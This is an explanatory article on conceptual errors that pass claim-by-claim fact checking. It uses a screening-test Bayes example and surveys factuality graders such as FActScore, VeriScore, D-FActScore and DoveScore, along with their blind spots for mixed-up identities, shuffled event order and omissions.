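# Detecting conceptual errors that pass claim-by-claim fact checking

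## What is a conceptual error that passes a fact check?

A conceptual error is a wrong account of how things relate, such as what causes what, what matters most, or where a rule applies. Unlike an ordinary factual mistake, it can occur in a text where every statement is true. Professional fact-checkers have to deal with these errors, which they usually call "technically true but misleading." *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats them as a limit on what those methods can do.

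The subject has become more pressing with language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. They now write more research summaries, medical answers and computer code than any human staff could read, so much of the checking falls to graders. A grader is a person or, often, another model that scores answers. One common design, the claim-by-claim grader, splits an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against a source. The share of claims that the source supports is the answer's factual precision.

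Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. An obvious approach is to check the work part by part, but this can catch only errors that are in individual parts.

### A true report with a wrong conclusion

Suppose a language model writes five lines about a patient who took a test in routine screening, without any symptoms:

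- The disease affects 1 person in 1,000.
- The test detects 99% of cases.
- The test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people.
- Ms A tested positive.
- Ms A should start treatment at once.

If the first four lines are true, a grader can look up each one and pass it. The fifth is a recommendation, so a grader might skip it as uncheckable, or pass it based on a guideline that patients with the disease should start treatment at once. Either way, factual precision is 100%, even though Ms A is very probably healthy.

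To see why, imagine that 100,000 people like her take the test. About 100 of them have the disease.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Negative result | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,094 people with a positive result, 99 are ill. That is 1.9%, or about 2%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

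P(ill | positive) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

The report would still be wrong if the test were more accurate. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* does the same calculation for an equally rare disease and a test with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. That test still produces 999 false alarms and 99 correct positives, so someone who tests positive has a 9% chance of having the disease.

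The 2% figure depends on the assumption about screening. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.99/0.05, or roughly 20, whatever they were before. If someone's symptoms already put her chance of disease at 10%, a positive result would raise it to 69%, and treatment might then be sensible. Treatment might even be sensible for Ms A if it were harmless and delay were deadly, but the report doesn't make that argument.

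Trained people often make this mistake. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and collaborators gave nearly the same problem (a disease affecting 1 in 1,000 people and a test with a 5% false positive rate) to 61 physicians, other hospital staff and medical students. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 14 of the 61 answered correctly, and the most common answer was 95%. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes two habits behind such answers. People mistake the chance of a positive test given the disease for the chance of the disease given a positive test (the inverse fallacy), and they give too little weight to how rare the disease is (base-rate neglect).

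Hefter and his co-authors also asked how sure people were. They gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students, and scored the answers from −4 (certain and wrong) to +4 (certain and right). The average score was −0.73, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Confident wrong answers point to a misconception, a wrong idea that someone holds, whereas hesitant ones look more like a gap in knowledge. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many readers would accept the last line of the report on Ms A.

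Language models have some of the same trouble. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly, and that the remaining errors clustered in questions that required this sort of probabilistic reasoning or involved knowledge that is still changing.

### Five kinds of conceptual error

The report on Ms A contains a faulty inference. Other texts contain other kinds of error, and it helps to sort the cases by the relation each text distorts.

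A text can present facts about different things as if they were all about one thing. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a model-written biography of "Dick Hanley" that combines facts about a swimmer and an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia's entry on one man or the other supports every statement, but a reader who knows neither man may conclude that the swimmer died in 1970, which is false. In the clinic example, the same error would be to take the 99% from one manufacturer's test and the 5% from another's.

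A text can also imply the wrong order or cause while describing each event correctly. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike's violence comes before a breakup and Amy's outing with John comes after it. If the outing is moved to the start and each event is left unchanged, Amy seems to have set off the violence. Sometimes the word "and" is enough to imply an order or a cause. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a man who had a fight with his partner and decided to leave her. Readers assume that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision, but the sentence would still be compatible with the facts if he had decided the week before.

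Decisive omissions and misplaced emphasis are harder to spot because the fault is in what is missing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center judge a system's answers about the scientists' own papers. One question concerned the trial runs of a microphone array before it went into service. The answer mentioned, among other things, that 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert called it "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons about improving the array. The expert also found a mistake in the sequence of the tests, which the software developer on the team missed. The system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, so the case illustrates the error but is weak evidence of how often current models make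 it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) documents the same error in news previews, which can be correct and still give a wrong idea of the article.

Another kind of conceptual error is applying a rule outside the range where it holds. Hefter and his co-authors cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid COVID test. A positive result meant a 2% chance of infection when 5 in 10,000 people were infected, but an 82% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 were. "A positive test means you have it" is therefore a decent rule during an outbreak but a terrible one when few people are infected.

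Research summaries are prone to this error because it is easy to restate a finding about some participants as a finding about people in general. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for shifts to unquantified statements such as "parental warmth is protective". For full articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original wording as their baseline and did not assess whether the broader statements might still be justified, and their newest models date from early 2025. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions and broad statements of this type higher than laypeople or experts did, which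 is relevant to using models as graders.

The last kind of error is an inference that does not follow. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes valid premises that lead to invalid conclusions. Ms A's treatment is one example. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gives another from American politics. A post gives accurate poverty figures under two presidents and encourages readers to credit one president's policies for the fall and blame the other's for the rise. It hardly mentions the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes.

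That post also leaves something out, and in general the five kinds overlap. If the first line of the report on Ms A were deleted, the bad inference would become a decisive omission. Other classifications group errors differently. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of model errors, puts mixed-up individuals, missing key details and reversed causes into a single class. Yi sorted 2,052 misleading public messages by their main mechanism and counted 24.8% as unsupported inference and 17.6% as omission or selective presentation, compared with 16% as fabrication or alteration. Fact-checkers had already picked out those messages, which came mostly from politicians and social media, so the shares in technical writing could be quite different.

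### Misleading texts and systems that lack understanding

Whether the text misleads its reader is a separate question from whether the system that wrote it understands the concept, though the two are easy to confuse.

Whether a text is misleading depends on who reads it. Yi defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true. A statistician who reads the report on Ms A will do the division and ask for a second test, but Ms A probably won't, so the same report will probably mislead her and not the statistician. *SoK* classes soundness as a semantic property, which depends on what the sentences mean, and misleadingness as a pragmatic one, which depends on what people infer from them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped "misleading" from their list of error types because it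 is a consequence that many different errors can have.

A valid inference from a true premise can still mislead. If tariffs on France will rise, it follows that tariffs will rise on France or some other European country. Chan and colleagues point out that readers of that conclusion will think tariffs might rise on other countries, though the premise gives them no reason to think so.

Understanding is a property of the system rather than of any one text. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish concepts from facts. The haiku is a concept because it consists of rules that sort poems into haikus and others, whereas Lincoln's birth year is a fact because no general rule comes with it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by performance over the whole range of questions about a subject.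 The average score must clear a pass mark, such as 0.7, and ridiculous answers must be very rare, with a probability below 0.001, for example. Anyone who thinks that understanding depends on a system's internal workings will find this definition inadequate, but on either view a single good answer is weak evidence of understanding.

A model can understand the concept and still write a misleading report, or write a sound report without understanding it. One model might work out Ms A's chance of disease correctly whenever anyone asks, for any prevalence, but write the five lines only because the clinic's template has no field for probabilities. Another might copy the correct 2% from a leaflet. Its report on Ms A would be fine, but it would write 2% again for the next patient, who has symptoms and a 10% chance of disease before the test, when the answer should be 69%.

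Mancoridis and colleagues give a real example of the second kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, failed to produce words that fit it, and correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

An editor can correct the report on Ms A by adding that about 98 of every 100 people with this result are healthy. But editing the report won't fix a model that lacks the concept, and anyone deciding whether to use that model for future reports needs to know about that gap.

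### Invented facts, hidden false claims and deception

Much of the worry about language models concerns hallucinations, which usually means plausible content that is false or unverifiable. If the model had made up the 99% detection rate, that would be a hallucination, and checking the figure against the test's documentation would expose it.

A single false claim deep in a technical text can be hard to notice and do great damage. One of the answers that Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected expanded "BVI noise", a term from the study of aircraft sound, as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then gave a consistent but wrong explanation. A non-expert could easily miss this, but a diligent checker can find it because the page contains a false statement. Similarly, if the report on Ms A gave the false-alarm rate as 0.05%, her chance of disease would seem to be about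 two in three and the advice would look reasonable, but a checker could still find the wrong number, which would be the only error.

The original report also rests on a single false claim, that a positive result makes the disease likely, but the reader supplies that claim. It is not among the report's five lines, so a grader that goes through them one by one doesn't check it. Chan and colleagues propose that a model write out the inferences readers are likely to draw so that a checker can test those as well, though they concede that the model may produce irrelevant or invented ones.

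A conceptual error need not involve an intent to deceive. In Yi's collection, 73.1% of the misleading messages seemed intended to steer readers towards an unwarranted view, as one might expect of election campaigns and viral posts, but not of clinic reports or research summaries. The five lines about Ms A would read the same whether their author wanted to frighten her, misunderstood the statistics or filled in a template, so a check of the text alone cannot determine which happened.

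## How do claim-by-claim graders work?

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that most of these graders follow. They asked three commercial language models for biographies of 183 people and checked the answers against Wikipedia. Earlier graders often marked whole sentences as right or wrong, which works badly for language models because their sentences can be partly right. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supports with information that it doesn't.

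### From a text to a score

Here is a short biography with one mistake in it:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. She died in Paris in 1934.

The grader first splits the text into atomic claims, usually by prompting a language model with a few worked examples. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, here by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". FActScore skips the rewriting because it checks each biography against one known Wikipedia article, but a grader that searches the whole web needs the name to find evidence for "She died in Paris". Next, the grader retrieves passages relevant to each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it.

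| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry | Supported |
| Marie Curie died in Paris | Not supported (she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps) |
| Marie Curie died in 1934 | Supported |

The last step combines the verdicts. For a text y, the formula is:

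FActScore(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of all claims in y)

The biography scores 5/6, or 83%. A model's overall score is its average over the prompts it doesn't decline to answer.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the grader, repeats these assumptions. The original study used biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy the assumptions fairly well.

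Even so, the score in the Curie example depends heavily on choices unrelated to the text. A wrong place of death lowers the score as much as a wrong Nobel Prize would. And if the splitter also listed "Marie Curie was born", "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes" and "Marie Curie died", the score would rise to 8/9, or 89%, for the same biography.

### What later designs changed

Most later work tries to adapt the procedure to texts less tidy than biographies. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which replaced the fixed source with Google searches. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, describes this as a way to balance accuracy, accessibility and timeliness. Searching lets the grader cover almost any topic, but the same answer may get a different score when the search results change.

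SAFE also rewrites vague claims and discards irrelevant ones. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried its procedure on five texts. It discarded 11% of the 211 claims, but more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer also criticize both FActScore and SAFE for trying to check everything, including sentences like "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", because a model can lose marks for a harmless comparison.

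The VeriScore grader extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It also reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting a claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step. When three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

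VeriScore also borrows from SAFE a remedy for an obvious weakness of factual precision, which is that a model can score 100% by making one safe claim. The remedy combines precision (P) with a measure of quantity (R):

R = (number of supported claims) / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers that different models give to the same type of question. If K were 10, the Curie biography would have a precision of 0.83, an R of 0.5 and a combined score of 0.63. But R gives a fact the same weight whether or not the reader needs it. Five more true facts about Curie, however trivial, would raise the combined score to 0.95.

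Rewriting a claim to make sense alone can cause a new problem, because the rewritten claim often contains more than one piece of information. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of "He began his wrestling career", which was true. The rewritten claim identified the wrestler as Fuerza Guerrera but gave another man's name as his real one, which made it false. DnDScore gives the judge both versions but has it check only the short one, using the long one as context. The context can also expose an error. "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed when the grader checked it alone, but failed once the context identified the woman as the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and the school as Wesleyan University.

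Medical answers are even harder because they are full of advice, reassurance and conditions ("if the pain gets worse, call a doctor"). When Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran VeriScore's extractor on 300 chatbot answers to patients, it extracted no claims from 44 of them. Their method, *MedScore*, therefore keeps advice and turns it into a general statement of the form "doing something is helpful for some conditions". For example, a suggestion that the patient see a specialist becomes "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful."

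*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses how finely to split text into claims by separating a core statement from its qualifiers. The paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments", has a core statement about population and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, TriQua gives the sentence two thirds of the marks, whereas a grader that treats it as one claim gives none. Qualifiers can also describe a cause or a sequence, so TriQua can check some relations that finer splitting would break up.

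Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to split sentences into claims. Before splitting a sentence, the model lists the relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time order and comparison. Training rewarded the model when its claims led the checker to the right verdict on the original sentence, and when they met a checklist of quality criteria.

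This splitter reached a macro-F1 of 71.8% across six test settings. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. On the same small model, VeriScore's prompt reached 69.8% and FActScore's reached 65.5%. The new splitter produced about 8 claims per text, compared with FActScore's 23, so splitting more finely did not make the checking more accurate. The results were much weaker on the two datasets where the grader had to judge a whole answer, with a balanced accuracy of about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

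### The case for these graders

Claim-by-claim graders are useful mainly because they locate errors. An editor who sees "Marie Curie died in Paris: not supported" knows what to fix, which she couldn't learn from a score of 7 out of 10. These graders also give credit to texts that are partly right, and they can reveal patterns across thousands of answers. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual precision in biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure, and errors were more common towards the end of a text.

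Claim-by-claim graders are also cheaper and faster than human checkers. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking, so the 6,500 biographies they later graded automatically would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues report that annotators needed about 12 minutes per sentence to check answers to the difficult factual questions in *FACTORY* (2025), so a 14-sentence answer would take nearly three hours. VeriScore takes about 100 seconds for an answer of that length, mostly on roughly 60 separate model calls and searches, according to Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues in *VeriFastScore* (2025). Their own grader extracts and judges all the claims in a single call, which makes the whole process 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's, though this measures agreement with another grader, not with people.

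Automatic graders agree well with people on biographies. In the original FActScore study, pairs of human annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the text. For each model, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score. This somewhat overstates the graders' accuracy, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims cancel out in the averages being compared. Liu and colleagues made a stricter, text-by-text comparison on 157 of the old ChatGPT biographies. They found correlations of 0.89 to 0.91 between TriQua's scores and human ones, with an average error of about 8 percentage points.

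The task is less clear-cut outside biographies, even for people. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 claims on a range of subjects against search results, and all three gave the same verdict on 82%.

Human annotators in *FACTORY* checked answers from six leading models from 2024 and 2025, all of which could use retrieved documents. Most of the models had a factual precision above 90% on LongFact, an older and easier set of questions, but precision was about 75% on the new questions and about 60% on the hardest subset. Chen and colleagues chose that subset partly because Claude and GPT models did badly on it, so 60% is not typical. Newer models may well do better on all three sets. As false claims become rarer in ordinary answers, conceptual errors may make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and factual precision will be a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

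### Grading the report on Ms A

Suppose a claim-by-claim grader receives the five lines about Ms A and can consult the medical literature and the clinic's records. The first four lines need little splitting into separate claims. The grader adds the names of the disease and the test, finds the relevant documents, and passes all four.

How a grader handles "Ms A should start treatment at once" depends on the grader's design. Rajendhran and colleagues quote a definition of verifiable claims that excludes "suggestions, advice, or instructions", so a grader that follows this definition drops the sentence. The report then scores 4/4, even though the dropped sentence is the only one that could lead directly to harm.

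Other graders would keep the line, but in different forms. (MedScore would probably leave out "Ms A tested positive" as a personal event. The scores below include it to keep them comparable.)

| Treatment of the advice | Claim that the grader checks | Likely verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | None | 4/4 = 100% |
| Keep it as written | Ms A should start treatment at once | Not supported | 4/5 = 80% |
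| Generalise to people who are ill | Starting treatment at once is helpful for people with the disease | Supported | 5/5 = 100% |
| Generalise to people who test positive | Starting treatment at once is helpful for people who test positive in screening | Not supported, if the grader finds guidance on confirmatory tests | 4/5 = 80% |

If the advice is kept as written, the grader fails it, but only because no document discusses what Ms A should do. It would fail "Ms A should have a second test", which is good advice, for the same reason. Inconclusive evidence is common. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results contradicted only 3% of the claims and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore counts both groups as unsupported.

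Only the last version catches the mistake for the right reason. MedScore's instructions point towards that version, since they require the model to take any conditions from the context, and the condition in the report is that Ms A tested positive, not that she is ill. But a model that confuses the two, as many physicians do, will write the third version and pass it. Even when the grader gets this right, the report's score of 80% is close to the Curie biography's 83%, and the scores alone don't show that the biography's error is about a place of death while the report's could put a healthy woman on medication.

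The advice at least gives the grader something to check. If the report stopped after "Ms A tested positive", she might still conclude that she was ill, but the report would score 100% under all of these designs.

### The assumption that carries the score

The formula adds up verdicts on single claims. Once the grader has its list of claims, the score doesn't depend on their order or on what a reader would infer from them together. Anyone who takes a high score to mean that a text is sound therefore assumes that if each claim is true on its own, the whole text is true. This can be called the independence assumption.

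Min and colleagues do not list this assumption among their three, but they acknowledge that it does not always hold. They warn that FActScore may be unsuitable for writing that contains "intentional or implicit deception". They also cite a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but omits important information. It describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it and became queen.

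The failure of this assumption is easy to confuse with ordinary faults in the grader's components. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the error would still pass a grader with a perfect splitter, search engine and judge.

In three medical answers that Huang and colleagues examined closely, only 14 of the 75 claims from FActScore's splitter were valid. The others had defects such as a missing condition, a vague reference or a repetition. The choice of splitter also has a large effect on scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same set of chatbot answers averaged 32% with FActScore's splitter, 70% with MedScore's and 82% with VeriScore's. Wanner and colleagues found a similar spread for biographies, from 33% to 61.5%, depending on how they split, rewrote and checked the claims. A factual precision of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it.

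Failed retrieval is also an ordinary fault. VeriScore found no support for a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the grader could not tell whether the claim was true. Huang and colleagues also saw the opposite problem, in which a claim was so general that many documents seemed to support it and the judge wrongly accepted it. Better searching and more careful rewriting of claims should reduce both problems.

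Links between facts are a harder case. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. Because the sentence states the link, a good splitter can keep it as a claim, and both of the 2026 designs try to do so. The report on Ms A leaves readers to infer the link, so even a perfect splitter would have no link to extract. Splitters can also easily lose relations that run across sentences, as Magomere and colleagues concede about their own sentence-by-sentence method.

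An alternative to splitting is to have a model judge the whole text at once, perhaps with a rubric. Liu and colleagues had models check short claims whole, with the evidence supplied, and this did better overall than any of the splitting methods. With the larger of their two main models, it beat the splitting method TriQua by only 86.2% to 85.9%. With the smaller one the gap was wider, at 87.6% to 83.5%, but they attribute much of it to faulty or ambiguous labels in the test data and to TriQua being too strict. Because the test used single claims, the result is weak evidence of whether a model would notice a misleading argument spread over several pages.

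The graders' high agreement with human annotators doesn't settle the matter either, because the annotators also judged short claims one at a time and so relied on the same independence assumption. If they had graded the report on Ms A this way, they too could have given it 100%. A real test needs texts in which every claim is true but the overall account is false. Chiang and Lee designed a revised score, D-FActScore, for such texts, and Zheng and colleagues built a collection of them called MontageLie.

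## How can true claims add up to a false account?

The easiest case to study is a biography that mixes up people with the same name. Chiang and Lee picked 500 shared names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. For each name, they gave language models five passages from Wikipedia, often about several different people, and asked for a biography.

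One model wrote a biography of John Hemming, a British historian who explored the Amazon. The biography gives correct details of his birth and childhood, but then says he attended Clapham Grammar School and took a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford. Those facts come from the Wikipedia articles on two other John Hemmings. As with Dick Hanley, Wikipedia supports every claim for at least one man of that name, so the biography scored 100% on FActScore.

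### People who share a name

In D-FActScore, Chiang and Lee's revised score, the grader first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against that article alone. The score is still the share of claims that pass. All the claims about Hemming form one group, so the grader can't use the other men's articles, and the score drops to 71%. If the text had made clear that it described three men, the grader would have formed three groups and the same facts could have passed.

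Three annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per text.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would think the text describes | People it actually describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but loses to it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. Anyone who chose between them by FActScore would have picked the more misleading model. All three models are old, so the table is a poor guide to how often current models mix people up.

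An automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 for the grouping, ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, but its scores were too high. It gave Llama 86.4%, which reflects only about half of the drop that the annotators found.

The same method could catch a clinic report that mixed figures from two manufacturers' tests, because the grader would have to check both figures against one product's documentation. The grader would find no error in the original report on Ms A, because all its figures belong to the right test. Chiang and Lee acknowledge a similar limit in their score, which cannot penalize a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

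### True events in a misleading order

MontageLie, the collection by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether graders notice when true events appear in the wrong order. It starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each summary, GPT-4o mini listed the events, a program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text that presented the events as happening in the shuffled order. Each true summary has four false versions, ranging from heavily to barely shuffled.

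The measure of shuffling is the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

shuffle degree = (number of pairs in the wrong order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the true story has four events:

1. Mr B developed a rash.
2. He took an antibiotic.
3. He saw a specialist.
4. He recovered.

Four events make six pairs. Swapping the first two events puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, so the shuffle degree is 1/6, or about 0.17. That one swap is enough to make the antibiotic look like the cause of the rash. Reversing all four events puts every pair in the wrong order, for a shuffle degree of 1. The least shuffled texts in MontageLie have a degree between 0.05 and 0.15, which requires at least five events, because swapping two neighbouring events then affects 1 pair in 10. The most shuffled have a degree between 0.80 and 0.90.

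Zheng and colleagues had two people check 200 of the false texts. At every level of shuffling, at least 96% of the texts differed in meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept the events intact.

They compared graders by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen true text higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. If two true texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the true text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. A grader that guesses gets 50%.

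Here are the results for three graders that all ran on GPT-4o mini, so the differences come from the method:

| Grader | Most shuffled | Second | Third | Least shuffled | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| Model reads the whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected of a method that ignores order. Three graders that split texts into sentences instead of atomic claims did slightly better, at 52% to 57%. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, but it was still wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

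DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own repair. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as "octopuses have three hearts", for which order doesn't matter. After checking each claim, it lists the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the text gives, and works out the shuffle degree between the two lists. The score is:

DoveScore = α × E × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × D

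E is the share of event claims that the source supports, D is the share of descriptive claims that it supports, and α is the share of all claims that are about events. The story of Mr B has only events, all of them true, so the version with one swap scores 1 × 1 × 5/6, or 83%.

That is an improvement on FActScore's 100%, but the Curie biography got the same score for a wrong place of death. The penalty depends on how many pairs are out of order, not on what the new order implies, so swapping two unrelated errands Mr B had run would lower the score as much as swapping the rash and the antibiotic. DoveScore also can't detect a false cause when the order is right. "Mr B took an antibiotic and recovered" suggests that the drug cured him, even if the rash would have cleared up anyway.

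DoveScore outperforms a whole-text score by about one point on average, but it does worse on the least shuffled texts, which are probably the closest to what a careless writer would produce. Its main advantage is that it can identify which events are out of place.

The MontageLie results have two limitations. A model wrote the false texts from fictional plots, so they may differ from the errors in real reports. The graders were also small or old. The largest was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and none dates from 2026. A current leading model might do much better when it reads the whole text, but a newer model wouldn't fix FActScore, which checks each claim separately.

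### News stories retold by newer models

In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite about 2,000 news articles as plain summaries and as short stories from the point of view of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a historian. For each text, the two models that hadn't written it judged whether it distorted who did what to whom or what caused what.

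Excluding neutral subjects such as trade and sport, 562 of the 1,445 stories did not contradict the original article. In 34% of those 562, at least one judge still found a distortion of responsibility. In one case, the article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner. The story said their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which no longer presents the alleged assault as something he did.

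Both judges agreed on only 27 of the 562 stories (about 5%), so the true rate could be anywhere between 5% and 34%, depending on how strict the standard is. The audit also looked only for contradictions, so it would pass an invented detail that is neither supported nor contradicted by the article. Such details lower a text's factual precision, so an ordinary claim-by-claim grader would have marked down some of these stories for them.

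The task also affects how often models distort responsibility. For the stories, the models were told to adopt a narrator's voice, which invites changes of emphasis. Both judges agreed that responsibility was distorted in 6.4% of the stories, but in only 0.4% of the plain summaries. This is fairly reassuring for people who use models to summarise. However, the judges often found that the summaries left out content or presented disputed claims as fact by dropping attributions such as "police said".

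### Missing facts

A missing fact is even harder to detect with claim-by-claim grading than a wrong order, because factual precision counts only the claims in the text. If the clinic deleted the line saying that 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, the share of true claims would stay at 100%.

Researchers often study this problem under the name "half-truths." *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. In its example, a statement that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for India's e-census omits that the government will supply them, so readers might think they have to buy one.

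A text can keep much of its source's content and still seriously mislead a reader if the facts it loses are caveats, counterevidence or conditions. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines this loss in news articles that several models discuss. A model compares the full list of an article's facts with those that survive the discussion, and judges whether the surviving facts alone would seriously mislead a reader. VeriScore's measure of quantity, R, would miss this kind of distortion because it gives every fact equal weight.

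*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions in 1,000 English and Chinese news articles into eight types, including missing background, missing viewpoints, missing comparisons, and risks that the article plays down. Missing comparisons are a familiar problem in research summaries too. "60% of patients improved on the drug" gives a very different impression once readers learn that 58% improved on a placebo.

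Most methods for correcting omissions compare the text with a fuller version. *What's Left Unsaid?* compares news previews with the complete articles. Misleading headlines usually stayed on the article's topic but changed its implications, and the best correction was often to restore some missing context with little rewriting. Headlines that suggested a false cause or a misleading scale were rarer, and correcting them often meant stating a relation or limit that the original had left implicit.

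*Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact, whereas most earlier systems only labeled the gap, for example with a category of omission. The detector can then use the meaning of the missing fact, which should help it tell a harmless omission from a serious one.

These methods suit news because a full article or other coverage of the same event is usually available for comparison. There may be no fuller version of the report on Ms A, so the grader would need prior knowledge that a recommendation based on a screening test should mention how likely the patient is to be ill. Yi found that models could often infer what readers would conclude from a misleading message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when it did so by omission.

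### Findings that lose their limits

Research summaries often omit the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee's study of generalisation includes an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In the original text, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this purpose. A grader could easily find support for the drug's effectiveness in the trial, but the summary omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week duration.

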